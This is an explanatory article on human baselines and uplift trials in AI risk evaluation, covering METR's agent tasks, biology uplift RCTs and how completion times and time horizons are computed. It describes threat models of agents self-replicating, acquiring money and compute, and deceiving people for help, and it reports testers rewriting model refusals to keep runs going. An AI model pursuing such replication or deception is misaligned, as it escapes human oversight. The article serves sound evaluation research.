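# Human baselines and uplift trials in measuring the risks of autonomous AI

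## What is a human baseline, and what is an uplift trial?

AI developers, government institutes and independent researchers test advanced AI models for abilities that could lead to serious harm. Someone with bad intentions could use a model to do harm they could not have done alone. AI systems could also cause harm by acting on their own to copy themselves to new computers, gather money and computing power, or do the research that leads to stronger AI. In either case, test scores alone are hard to interpret. To make sense of a score of 60% on a set of programming tasks, for example, we need to know whether professional programmers score 90% or 10%.

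Human baselines and uplift trials are the two main ways testers bring people into the measurement. A human baseline is the measured or estimated performance of people on a task, used as the reference for the result of an AI system that does the task itself. An uplift trial is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with AI help and how well similar people do it without, usually with random assignment to the two groups. Researchers use uplift trials to study misuse. For AI that acts alone they rely mostly on baselines, because there is no human user whose performance could rise.

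### AI agents and task suites

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, only produces text. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop, so that it can take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists memory, a computer interface and web browsers as typical tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines agents more narrowly, as systems that make plans and adapt to uncertain outcomes with little or no human oversight.

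*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of the loop from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. An ordinary program, called the scaffolding, sends the model a goal and a list of available actions. The model may write out some reasoning and then names its next action, such as a command to run or a web page to open. The scaffolding carries out the action, adds the outcome to the text, and sends it all back to the model for the next step. The run ends when the agent returns an answer or is plainly stuck.

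Researchers test agents on agentic task suites, which are sets of multi-step computer tasks scored on the outcome. Kinniment and colleagues used twelve tasks, from finding a password in a file system to retraining an open model, and a person judged each run as complete, partially complete or not complete. Later suites are much larger. *Think Fast* (2026) describes METR's HCAST as having 189 tasks in 78 families, across machine learning, cybersecurity, software engineering and general reasoning, with a program that checks the files or values the agent produces.

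An agent's score depends on both its underlying model and elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, budget and training that testers use to bring out the model's best performance. Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude, and warned that their results did not set an upper limit on the risk from those models, because better prompts, custom tools or further training could produce a more capable agent from the same model. A failed test is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability than a passed test is that the model has it. The agents also sometimes refused tasks, because the developers had trained both models to decline unethical requests. A human overseer rewrote these refusals as statements of willingness and let the runs continue, since the aim was to measure capability (what a system can do when asked) rather than propensity (what it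 tends to do when free to choose).

### Replication, resources and research

Autonomous replication means that an AI system sets up and sustains working copies of itself without human help. Such an agent would rent a server, install its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and scaffolding there, start the copy and keep paying the bill. Kinniment and colleagues studied replication together with adaptation. Their definition required a system to make money, buy computing power with it, install and improve itself on new machines, and notice when a strategy fails and try another. Their tasks included two small parts of this, setting up an open model on a rented cloud server and writing a script that restarts the agent whenever its machine reboots. A system could meet their definition without being able to steal its weights from its developer, because a leak or a theft by others might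 give it access to them anyway. They worried mainly that once thousands or millions of copies can run for years outside human control, it becomes much harder to limit what the system might do.

Resource acquisition means an AI system obtaining money, accounts or computing power by its own actions. For example, an agent might register on a freelance site, deliver some work, take the payment into its own wallet and spend it on server time. In 2023 the METR agents often failed near the start of such a sequence because they could not create an account with an email provider or a similar service. The same actions are legitimate when an owner asks for them, and *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) counts acquiring computational, financial or informational resources as a risk only when it goes beyond the agent's intended scope. A capability test cannot make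 this distinction, because opening an account takes the same skill whether or not anyone wanted it opened.

AI research automation means that AI systems do AI research and development tasks without a human directing the steps. Much of this work is programming and running experiments. One of the twelve tasks in the METR suite was to download an open model and train it further so that it could handle longer texts. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used seven harder tasks in machine learning engineering, each rated at eight hours of human work. This work is not harmful in itself, but automating it could speed up the growth of AI capabilities, including dangerous ones. AI research acceleration, by contrast, is the factor by which AI use speeds up AI progress, whether or not people remain involved. A laboratory whose researchers all work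 with AI assistants might have a good deal of acceleration with very little automation.

### An uplift trial in a biology laboratory

An uplift trial measures how much access to AI changes people's performance, compared with similar people who don't have it. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running such studies. The interviews covered 16 studies, with a median of 110 participants. Biology was the most common subject, and others included software engineering, medicine and the social sciences. Paskov and colleagues call "uplift" a misnomer because some of these studies find no gain, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label for much the same reason.

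In biology, comparisons with a human baseline had caused alarm before anyone ran a large trial. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial that followed, recounts in a post for METR (2026) that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. It was unclear whether a beginner could turn such a model's knowledge into laboratory work, and the earlier attempts to find out were very small. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested ten volunteers from the staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI completed the procedure, compared with one of the five without. The study was too small to distinguish this difference from chance.

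*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 novices, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use large language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone, on devices that blocked the known AI tools. Everyone had the same four-hour introduction to language models beforehand. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a comparatively safe virus as a stand-in. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

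The team's main measure, registered before the trial began, was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks (cell culture, DNA assembly, and virus production). Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four.

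This does not prove that AI was useless, because there were only nine successes in all, and two more in the AI group would have put it ahead. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates it saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Unlike the main result, the results on the separate tasks mostly favored the AI group. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's plain-language account, reports that the AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in cell culture (69% against 55%), and slightly worse on DNA assembly (16% against 18%).

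Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered result. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this sort by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval (the range to which the model assigns 95% of the probability) from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a slight hindrance and a doubling, but the data are evidence against a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase in novices' success.

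They do so only for mid-2025 models. The participants started with systems such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and according to METR's post, four new frontier models came out during the trial. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice, even on a step that needed no laboratory skill. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could well find more uplift. Finding out how much more would require running the trial again, and the original cost $1.9 million.

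Righetti points out that an uplift trial measures the combined effect of what a model can do and how well people use it. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. The people using the model were beginners, which is realistic for testing what beginners can do but could understate the danger from users with more practice.

### A human baseline for a programming task

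In an ordinary agent task, by contrast, the agent works alone. In one task that Kwa and colleagues list, the agent receives example files that show the same data in two formats, and it has to work out the conversion rules and write a short program that applies them. The task's human length is 56 minutes. For most tasks in the collection, the researchers got this figure by recruiting people, called baseliners, to attempt the task against the clock. For 21 of the 169 tasks, they relied on their own estimates. The agent makes about eight attempts at each task, and an automatic check marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The researchers use the 56 minutes only to measure the task's size. They can use results from many tasks of different sizes to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which they predict that the model will succeed with a stated probability, usually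 50% or 80%.

A human baseline depends on which people are tested. Kwa and colleagues used professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. These baseliners were "low-context", meaning that they were skilled but new to the particular project, unlike someone who works on it regularly. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) instead proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who work under the same instructions and with the same tools as the AI system. An agent could easily beat that group and still fall well short of the professionals, so "human level" has a fixed meaning only when the reference group is specified.

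A human baseline can also include people who use AI. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can build and improve AI agents, two people attempted each task with a soft limit of four hours, and they could use Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. On most tasks, the agent being tested did worse than the better of the two people. This compares an AI system working alone with a person who can use one, which is useful to an employer. It does not show what the person could do unaided, and it is not an uplift trial because no group worked without AI.

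Estimating how long tasks take, instead of timing them, adds error. For 96 tasks in *APEX-Agents* (2026), a suite of professional office work, experts estimated an average of 1.70 hours, but experts who then did the tasks from scratch took an average of 1.37 hours. An agent that can do these tasks would therefore look more capable if its performance were judged by the estimated times than by the measured ones.

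Baselines are also used to study misuse, as the virology questions show. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, asks developers who publish a human baseline to state how many people took part, how they were recruited, and what qualifications and resources they had. An uplift trial differs from a baseline in that it measures how much the AI helps people do the work.

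| | Uplift trial | Human baseline for an agent task |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | People, some of them with AI help | An AI agent alone; people attempt the same task separately |
| What testers compare | People with AI against people without it | The agent's result against the people's score or time |
| What number comes out | A difference or ratio between groups: 5.2% against 6.6% for Hong and colleagues | The agent's success rate on a task of known human length, such as 56 minutes for Kwa and colleagues |
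| Which question it answers | How much more can these people do with this AI system? | How demanding a task can this AI system complete by itself? |

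## Why are uplift trials not used for risks in which AI acts alone?

To find out whether an AI agent could copy itself to a new server or run a research project unaided, testers need to know how often it succeeds without help. An uplift trial instead measures how much better people do when they have the AI. A model can help people a great deal with a task it cannot do itself, and it can also do a task well without adding anything to what a skilled person achieves.

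AI developers already test for human misuse and autonomous risks in different ways. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes testing practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). It says that tests simulating large parts of a threat from start to finish may use controlled trials for human misuse and "different approaches for autonomous risks". It gives an uplift trial with biology novices as the example for misuse, and a test of whether a model can find and exploit new software vulnerabilities without human guidance as the example for autonomy.

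### The argument in five steps

1. In misuse, a person causes the harm, and the AI contributes by making that person more likely to succeed.
2. An uplift trial estimates this contribution: U = P(success, human with AI) − P(success, human alone).
3. When an AI system acts alone, the risk depends on a different probability: A = P(success, AI alone).
4. U does not determine A.
5. Therefore an uplift trial does not measure the capability on which autonomous risk depends.

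Step 1 resembles Romero-Severson and colleagues' general account of AI risk, in which an AI capability is neutral in itself and becomes risky only through an actor's intentions and actions. That account fits a novice in a laboratory, but it fits less well when the AI system itself rents the server and starts the copy, unless the system counts as the actor. In that case, there is no separate person whose performance a trial could compare.

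Step 3 is only the claim that the risk depends on A. A high A is not enough for harm, because an agent that could replicate might never try, or its developer might stop it. But if A is close to zero, the agent is unlikely to cause this kind of harm, whatever its propensities.

The whole argument depends on step 4. Researchers calculate U from two groups of people. A belongs to a third condition, which an ordinary uplift trial does not include.

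### Two invented cases

Suppose a novice attempting a laboratory procedure succeeds 5% of the time alone and 40% of the time with advice from a chatbot. The chatbot alone succeeds 0% of the time, because it can't do physical work. Now suppose an expert engineer has to install a language model on a rented server and keep it running. The expert succeeds 90% of the time with or without AI, and an AI agent working alone succeeds 70% of the time.

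| | Novice in a laboratory | Expert engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 5% | 90% |
| Human with AI | 40% | 90% |
| AI alone | 0% | 70% |
| Uplift as a difference (U) | 35 percentage points | 0 |
| Uplift as a ratio | 8 | 1 |

The agent should rank above the chatbot for autonomous risk, but ranking the two systems by uplift would put the chatbot first and give no reason to worry about the agent.

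Changing the formula does not help. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift as the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people alone. It also proposes a "synergy ratio", which divides the performance of people with AI by the human's or the AI's solo score, whichever is higher. In the invented cases, the synergy ratio is again 8 for the novice and 1 for the expert. In the expert's case, the agent's solo score could be anything from 0% to 90% without changing either ratio.

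An uplift trial does not put a ceiling on how well an AI system can do alone, because people using the system sometimes do worse than it does by itself, even though they could hand over the whole task and submit whatever comes back. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems that they could solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). But the models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which the paper attributes to poor use of the models.

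The study has weaknesses as a trial. Ten of the participants alternated between the two conditions in a fixed order rather than a random one, and participants necessarily knew whether they had AI. The comparison with the models alone was also uneven. In one long virology task, the novices received the key published paper while the models had to find the literature themselves, which should have favored the novices. So the result is fair evidence that a trial can find a large uplift and still underestimate what the AI can do by itself, at least on tasks that need no physical work. Zhang and colleagues could see this only because they had tested the models separately. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, a chatbot alone could not have completed anything, because success required handling cells and DNA.

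An agent's success rate also does not determine how much faster its users work, because they spend time writing instructions and checking results.

### Why experts replace novices

People are the treated subjects in an uplift trial, but in a test of an agent they serve only to show how hard the task is. A time horizon is the amount of human labor that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. A note on the limits of time horizons, which one of the method's main developers wrote for METR (2026), warns against reading this figure as the length of time an AI can work independently. The AI usually finishes much faster than a person would.

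The two kinds of study recruit different people because people play different roles in them. Misuse trials often recruit novices because the fear is that AI will let many more people do what only specialists can do now. Specialists, like the invented expert, have less room to improve. But novices would be a poor measure of a task's difficulty, because many would fail, and a failed attempt yields no completion time. Those who succeeded would spend much of their time learning the necessary skills, so a task that is short for a professional could appear to require a week.

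Another reason is that an agent doing AI research or running its own servers is doing the work of a trained engineer, so a trained engineer is the natural comparison. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* grades cybersecurity tasks by the experience they typically require, from less than one year for an apprentice to ten years or more for an expert. It grades software tasks that test autonomy by hours of human work. The choice of professional also matters, because the best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would finish METR's tasks faster than its baseliners did.

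### Speed, cost and length

Frontier models now change from week to week, as Vaccaro and colleagues observe, while large studies with human participants can take months. A researcher told Paskov and colleagues why a team can't easily meet a reviewer's request for results on another model: "It's not a static benchmark that you can just re-run." The team would have to recruit new participants. With an agentic task suite, testers pay people once and can then run each new model on the same tasks, though METR, in its note, calls both building the tasks and timing people on them "super expensive".

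The Frontier Model Forum estimates that mostly automated comparisons between models take days, and that tests of specific dangerous abilities take from a few days to a couple of weeks. By contrast, it calls uplift studies "extremely resource intensive" and suggests that developers might run them periodically to assess the risk from AI models in general, instead of repeating them for each release.

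Long tasks make the difference greater. Suppose a task takes a skilled person 16 hours, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 50% to 70% at the usual 5% significance level. They need about 90 people in each of two groups, or 2,880 hours on one task. Timing three experts on the same task takes 48 hours. Three people give only a rough idea of the task's length, but the trial's hours would be enough to time three people on each of 60 such tasks.

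Autonomous risks may also arise earlier than misuse risks. Misuse by people with few resources typically becomes a serious concern only after wide release, so developers can test for it shortly before then. The Forum warns that a model with autonomous capabilities might take unexpected actions even in a controlled setting, before any release. A trial that takes months and gives a hundred outsiders access to the model is poorly suited to testing for that risk.

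Cost and delay alone would not rule out uplift trials for autonomous risk. Trials in biology are also expensive and slow, but researchers run them because nothing else measures how much a novice gains from AI. For autonomous risk, a trial would measure the wrong quantity, because the risk depends on what the AI can do without human help.

### What the people who run uplift trials report

Paskov and colleagues sorted the problems that their 16 interviewees described into nine groups. They judged only one, unannounced changes to the AI system during a study, to be specific to language models, with little or no precedent in earlier kinds of trial. One interviewee working on a cybersecurity study found that the model refused many more requests after an update, and the team could no longer use the earlier version.

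Several other problems come from the participants. People in the control group may secretly use AI, which is much easier to get than an experimental drug. Those in the AI group know they have it, and their expectations may affect their performance. Skill with AI varies and keeps growing. An interviewee from an AI company expected complete beginners to show little uplift, though the same people might succeed after six months of practice. Researchers who study attackers cannot recruit them, so they use students or professionals instead.

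Testing an agent alone removes some of these problems. There is no control group to keep away from AI and no user with expectations, and testers can often finish before the model changes. But the quality of elicitation varies, much as users' skill does, and realism remains a problem. One interviewee pointed out that finding no uplift on one route to a harm does not rule out uplift on routes that nobody studied. Similarly, an agent that fails one version of a replication task might succeed at another.

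The interviews took place in July and August 2025. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 experts; 16 agreed, and only one of them worked at an AI company. The list of problems therefore reflects work at universities and independent institutes more than the companies' internal trials.

### What if a person launches the agent?

Someone might start a self-replicating agent on purpose. That person would then be responsible for the harm, and it would seem natural to ask how much AI had increased their ability to cause it.

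Such a person succeeds only if the launch works and the agent then keeps going without help. Suppose the chances are 90% and 2%, so that the plan succeeds 1.8% of the time. Making the launch certain to work would raise this only to 2%, while a model that sustains itself half the time would raise it to 45%. In this example, nearly all the danger comes from what the agent does alone.

A trial would also have a control group that could not succeed, because people without AI cannot launch an AI agent. The uplift would therefore equal the success rate of the group with AI, and the ratio of the two groups' success rates would be infinite for any model that ever succeeded. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that AI has made a previously incapable person capable, but here it would show only that the model had succeeded at least once. If researchers counted damage instead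 of replication, the control group could use conventional malware, but the study would then be an ordinary misuse trial.

Part of the objection still holds. If the agent repeatedly needs its owner's help, for example to pass an identity check whenever it opens an account, its success rate when working alone understates the danger. Comparing people who have a new model with people who have an older, freely available one would also make sense, because it would show what releasing the new model adds. In both cases, an uplift trial could usefully supplement a test of the agent alone.

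### The case for measuring people and AI together

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety research should measure what people can do with AI. Standard benchmarks test a model without a user, and studies that involve people often ask them only to judge its answers. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke harmful output and usually stop once they get it, so the exercise doesn't show whether a person could act on it. These are good criticisms of how developers test for misuse.

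These criticisms are weaker when applied to tests for autonomy. Vaccaro and colleagues define the harm they want to measure as an increase in a user's ability, which excludes systems that act without a user. Their design also tests people alone, people with AI, and AI alone. They include the AI-alone condition partly to catch cases in which the person just passes on the model's output. A test of an autonomous agent is this AI-alone condition, with a human baseline to show how hard the task is.

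A related criticism, which is harder to answer, is that current benchmarks focus narrowly on whether agents complete tasks autonomously. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) makes this criticism and proposes tests in which a user can work with the agent. Many agents work under partial supervision, but METR's tasks include no extended exchange with a person. METR acknowledges in its note that this leaves long time horizons ambiguous. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who works entirely independently, and the tasks cannot distinguish the two.

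An agent that succeeds 20% of the time alone, but 90% of the time with two short hints, is more dangerous than the first figure suggests if it can get those hints by hiring or deceiving someone. So this objection still applies to agents that need occasional help. Measuring success at several levels of human help would address it. Such tests involve people, but they don't require subtracting what those people could do without AI. Existing standards for trials don't settle how to run these tests. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* says its framework may not fully anticipate how people will interact with more autonomous systems.

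### Is a human baseline just another comparison?

Both methods compare something with human performance, so the contrast between them may look overstated. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, used a control group and also compared their novices with a baseline group of experts, who had the internet but no language models. The novices with AI did better than the experts on three of the four task sets for which expert results existed.

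Paskov and colleagues' distinction between control groups and baselines explains why uplift trials are not used for risks in which AI acts alone. A control group is the comparison group within a study that lets researchers identify what the AI caused, while a baseline is a reference point that helps them interpret a result. Without a control group, researchers could not estimate uplift. Without human completion times for a suite of agentic tasks, they would still know that the agent completed, say, 60% of the tasks, but not how demanding those tasks were. Because a baseline only helps interpret the result, baseliners don't need to be randomly assigned and can do their work a year before the model exists.

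The reply shows that the two comparisons serve different purposes, but a baseline still depends on choices about people, time and tools. Whether to allow AI assistance is becoming the hardest of these choices. *Principles and Guidelines* notes that many capability thresholds in use refer to automating expert-level work without specifying whether the expert has AI. An agent might match an engineer who works unaided but fall well short of one who uses a coding assistant, so the same test result could put the agent above or below such a threshold.

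## How are human completion times collected?

Human completion times, such as the 56 minutes for the data-conversion task, come from a long procedure, and researchers could have done many of its steps differently. The procedure is best documented for METR's HCAST suite. Kwa and colleagues used 97 HCAST tasks from 46 families, along with two smaller collections, in their study of time horizons.

### Designing a task that people and agents can both do

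An HCAST task consists of instructions, starter resources and a scoring program. The instructions run from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs. The resources are usually code, data and documentation, such as the example files for the data-conversion task. The scoring program rates the outcome between 0 and 1. Many tasks allow only a pass or a fail. For the others, the designers choose a target score, and anything below it counts as a failure for both people and agents.

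Someone also has to complete each task at least once to show that it is possible with the instructions given. Many of these trial runs were done by METR staff or under looser conditions, so Kwa and colleagues left them out of the baselines.

Automatic scoring excludes work whose quality is a matter of judgment, but human grading can be inconsistent. Kwa and colleagues had people grade solutions to programming issues from one of METR's internal code repositories. Grades from different contractors correlated at only 50–60%, compared with 88–91% for the repository's maintainers.

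### Who the baseliners are

David Rein, the lead author of HCAST, explains in episode 47 of the AI safety podcast AXRP that METR times contractors with experience in the relevant field. He argues that timing random people would reveal little because they don't do these tasks in real life. METR tries to match the contractors to suitable tasks, but some failed because they lacked the expertise for the task they got.

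Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, worried that timing only people who can do a task makes hard and easy tasks look alike. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand takes a couple of minutes. Solving a simple differential equation may take no longer for someone who has learned how, although far fewer people can do it. Rein replied that METR wants to leave expertise out of the measure because other benchmarks already test whether models can answer questions that few people can. He hopes completion time is closer to a measure of how many actions a task requires. A time of 56 minutes therefore describes the work for someone who already knows the field and excludes the years spent learning it.

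### Same instructions, same tools

HCAST baseliners work on the same software platform as the agents. The platform records the baseliners' screens and audio so that reviewers can check for cheating. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its current measurements, says that people generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents and that METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible.

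Kwa and colleagues discarded HCAST attempts in which people cheated, including by using forbidden AI tools. The machine learning engineers who set the baselines for RE-Bench, one of the smaller collections, could use AI, which may have raised their scores. Banning AI makes the recorded time longer than a professional who normally works with an assistant would need, and allowing it makes the time depend on how good the assistants were that year.

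Identical conditions also burden people and agents differently. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts to see how baseliners spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners often spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Baseliners also spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they had once known, such as how to set up port forwarding on a network.

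This overhead would have made times for the shortest tasks useless. For 66 tasks that take a few seconds each, METR's employees used a custom web app. Its timer started after the general instructions and stopped when the employee chose an answer. The team made three or four attempts at each task and removed draft tasks that more than one person failed. Of the 249 attempts used in the study, 236 succeeded.

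### Pay, time limits and giving up

METR paid HCAST baseliners a bonus for completing a task and another for being faster than other baseliners. It paid for up to eight hours per task, and according to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, it mostly stopped attempts at that point.

These incentives discourage people from working slowly, but they also encourage them to give up on tasks. A contractor who was stuck could expect to earn more by guessing quickly or giving up, then moving on to another task. Reviewers saw people abandon tasks that seemed within their abilities. Paying by the hour without bonuses would remove both this reason to quit and the incentive to work quickly.

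To gauge how much this mattered, Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the baseliners, using the same method as for AI models. It was about 1.5 hours, although people paid to work for up to eight hours might be expected to have a horizon of about eight hours. The team considers the result artificially low because many failures seemed to come from the payment scheme rather than the difficulty of the tasks.

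### Turning the attempts into one number

Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts across the three collections, totaling 2,529 hours. For HCAST, they kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460. This ratio isn't a clean success rate for people on HCAST, because they also removed attempts with problems such as forbidden AI use, and attempts at tasks outside their selection. Elsewhere the paper gives the same 286 successes out of 558 attempts, but that total includes RE-Bench, so it doesn't give a clean HCAST rate either.

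Since 21 of the 97 tasks had only estimated times, the 286 successes cover 76 tasks, or a little under four per task on average. The recorded length of a task is the geometric mean of its successful times. To calculate it, researchers multiply the n times together and take the nth root:

t = (t₁ × t₂ × … × tₙ)^(1/n)

A few people take far longer than everyone else to complete a task, and the geometric mean gives them less influence than an ordinary average does. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean better predicts AI models' success. Ordinary averages would have made METR's times about 25% longer.

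Excluding failed attempts can affect the estimated completion time more than the choice of average does. Suppose five professionals attempt a task and three succeed, in 40, 60 and 90 minutes. The other two either work for a long time before failing or quit almost at once.

| | Failures after long work | Failures after quitting early |
|---|---|---|
| Successful times (minutes) | 40, 60, 90 | 40, 60, 90 |
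| Time spent before failing (minutes) | 120, 240 | 10, 15 |
| Geometric mean of successes only | 60 | 60 |
| Geometric mean of all five times | 91 | 32 |

METR's method gives 60 minutes in both cases. When the two people fail after long work, this is too short for the whole group. Both had already spent more than 90 minutes, so even if they had eventually finished, the median time of the five would be 90 minutes. The 91 minutes in the last row is also too low, because it counts their stopping times as finishing times. When the two people quit early, their attempts are almost no evidence of how long the task takes, and including them gives 32 minutes, less than anyone who finished the task needed.

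Kwa and colleagues dropped failed attempts partly because working out how the chance of success grows with time would have taken many more attempts per task. They also wanted to exclude failures that have no equivalent in AI models, such as those of people who got bored or were interrupted. They acknowledge that dropping failures makes tasks look shorter than they are, and so makes models look less capable. The bias is worst for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

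The time limit adds to the bias. If most people need ten hours for a task and METR stops them at eight, only unusually fast people will record a successful time. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper* gives similar reasons to think the measured times are at least slightly too low. Rein suggests using survival analysis, a method from medical research, which would treat a failure after four hours as evidence that the task takes longer than four hours. This would use the information in the first column of the table without making the mistake in its last row, but it would require more people per task. It also assumes that people who stopped were no further from success than others who had worked as long, which isn't true of people who quit because they are stuck.

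*Think Fast* collected 733 human attempts at problems from 12 benchmark families and, like METR, used only the 495 correct ones, but it took the ordinary average when a problem had several correct attempts. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a test of agents on office software, requires people to revise work that fails an expert's check and counts the extra time. This avoids discarding the people who found a task hardest, provided they can fix their mistakes, but it doesn't work when a baseliner lacks the knowledge to finish.

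The OfficeVal procedure also checks how much people's completion times differ. Two people do each task, and if the slower takes more than 1.3 times as long as the faster, the researchers time a third person. In the invented example, times of 40 and 60 minutes would trigger this rule. With only one successful attempt, the task's recorded length could have been anything from 40 to 90 minutes, depending on who did it.

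### Newcomers and insiders

Timing people with little context instead of project insiders can change the result far more than any of these calculations. Kwa and colleagues compared the two groups on the issues from METR's internal repository. A maintainer took 5 minutes to fix an error caused by a missing folder, while a contractor took 81 minutes. On another issue, a maintainer took 20 minutes, while a contractor took 113 minutes and produced a solution that still needed changes. Overall, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long.

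The comparison covers four pieces of work, and one of the contractors did a slightly different version of the task, so the exact range means little. But a gap this large is hard to attribute to chance. Contractors often didn't know the project's tools, while maintainers already knew where to look. HCAST tasks are meant to need little such background, so the gap should be smaller there.

METR concludes that its times are probably too long for professionals doing equivalent work in their usual jobs. Dropping failures makes the times too short, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. Dropping failures misstates how long the contractors themselves would take, whereas the contractors' lack of context matters only when someone uses their times to predict an insider's. An employer can treat a contractor's time as a reasonable guide to what a new hire could do, but it is a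 poor guide to what the engineer who wrote the code could do.

METR's note on the limits of its method says that different conventions for human times could change a time horizon by a factor of more than 1.25, and that consistency matters most.

### When researchers estimate the time instead

For tasks with no successful attempt to average, Kwa and colleagues estimated times from trial runs that didn't follow the strict baseline rules and from the times of similar tasks. Such estimates are most common for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

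The HCAST contributor's *Notes* give a reason to distrust some of these figures. Nobody completed the contributor's task under baseline conditions, so METR based its estimate mainly on the hours reported by a playtester whom the contributor had recruited. Both earned more if the reported number was higher. The contributor insists that they were honest, and this is one person's account of one task, but such a payment rule could inflate estimates for the tasks that have no measured time to check them against.

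*APEX-Agents* gives both expert estimates and measured completion times for 96 office tasks, so the estimates can be checked directly. The people timed had neither written nor reviewed the tasks. The estimates averaged 1.70 hours, about 24% more than the measured average of 1.37 hours. The paper reports a larger error of 33% because it compares the measured average with the average estimate for all 480 tasks in the suite (1.82 hours).

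The exercise also exposed minor faults in the instructions, scoring rules or other details of 10% of the tasks, a check that teams miss if they only estimate completion times.

Estimates can also be too low. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software issues, includes experts' estimates of how long each issue takes, given in broad ranges. Kwa and colleagues had baseliners do four of the issues rated at under 15 minutes, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two issues rated at one to four hours each took between two and three hours. Part of the difference arises because the experts assumed an engineer who had a few hours to get to know the code, which the baseliners didn't have. Six issues are too few to establish a general error rate, but together with the APEX result they rule out a simple fix such as cutting every estimate by a quarter.

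### What published baselines report

Readers can judge these choices only if researchers describe them. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 published human baselines and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support reliable comparisons between people and AI. They also provide a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting a baseline.

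*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, says developers should describe the participants, give statistics on their performance, and disclose any differences between the human test and the AI test. Developers should also justify any difference in how they summarise the human and model results. Those without a human baseline should explain why one was inappropriate or not feasible, and offer another reference point, such as expert judgment or the scores of earlier models.

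Even the number of participants can be hard to report. *Think Fast* has 31 participation records from two sources with no common way of identifying participants, so it can't report how many different people took part.

### What baselines cost

Rein estimated from memory that the HCAST baselines cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, and possibly the low hundreds of thousands. He says creating the tasks is even more expensive and difficult. After building a benchmark, a team may therefore have little money left to time people on it.

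Experts' wages are a growing part of the cost, because more capable agents must be tested on longer tasks. Suppose a suitable professional charges $100 an hour. Three successful attempts at a one-hour task cost $300, while three at a task that takes a working month (167 hours) cost about $50,000. If only half of the month-long attempts succeed, collecting three completion times costs about twice as much. Rein doubts whether METR can keep measuring human completion times this way once tasks take weeks or months.

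## How does human time become a measure of AI autonomy?

Once every task in a suite has a human time, researchers can plot an agent's success rate against that time. Agents complete nearly all the tasks that take people a few seconds, and they succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to this decline, and the agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to a 50% success rate.

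### From success rates to a time horizon

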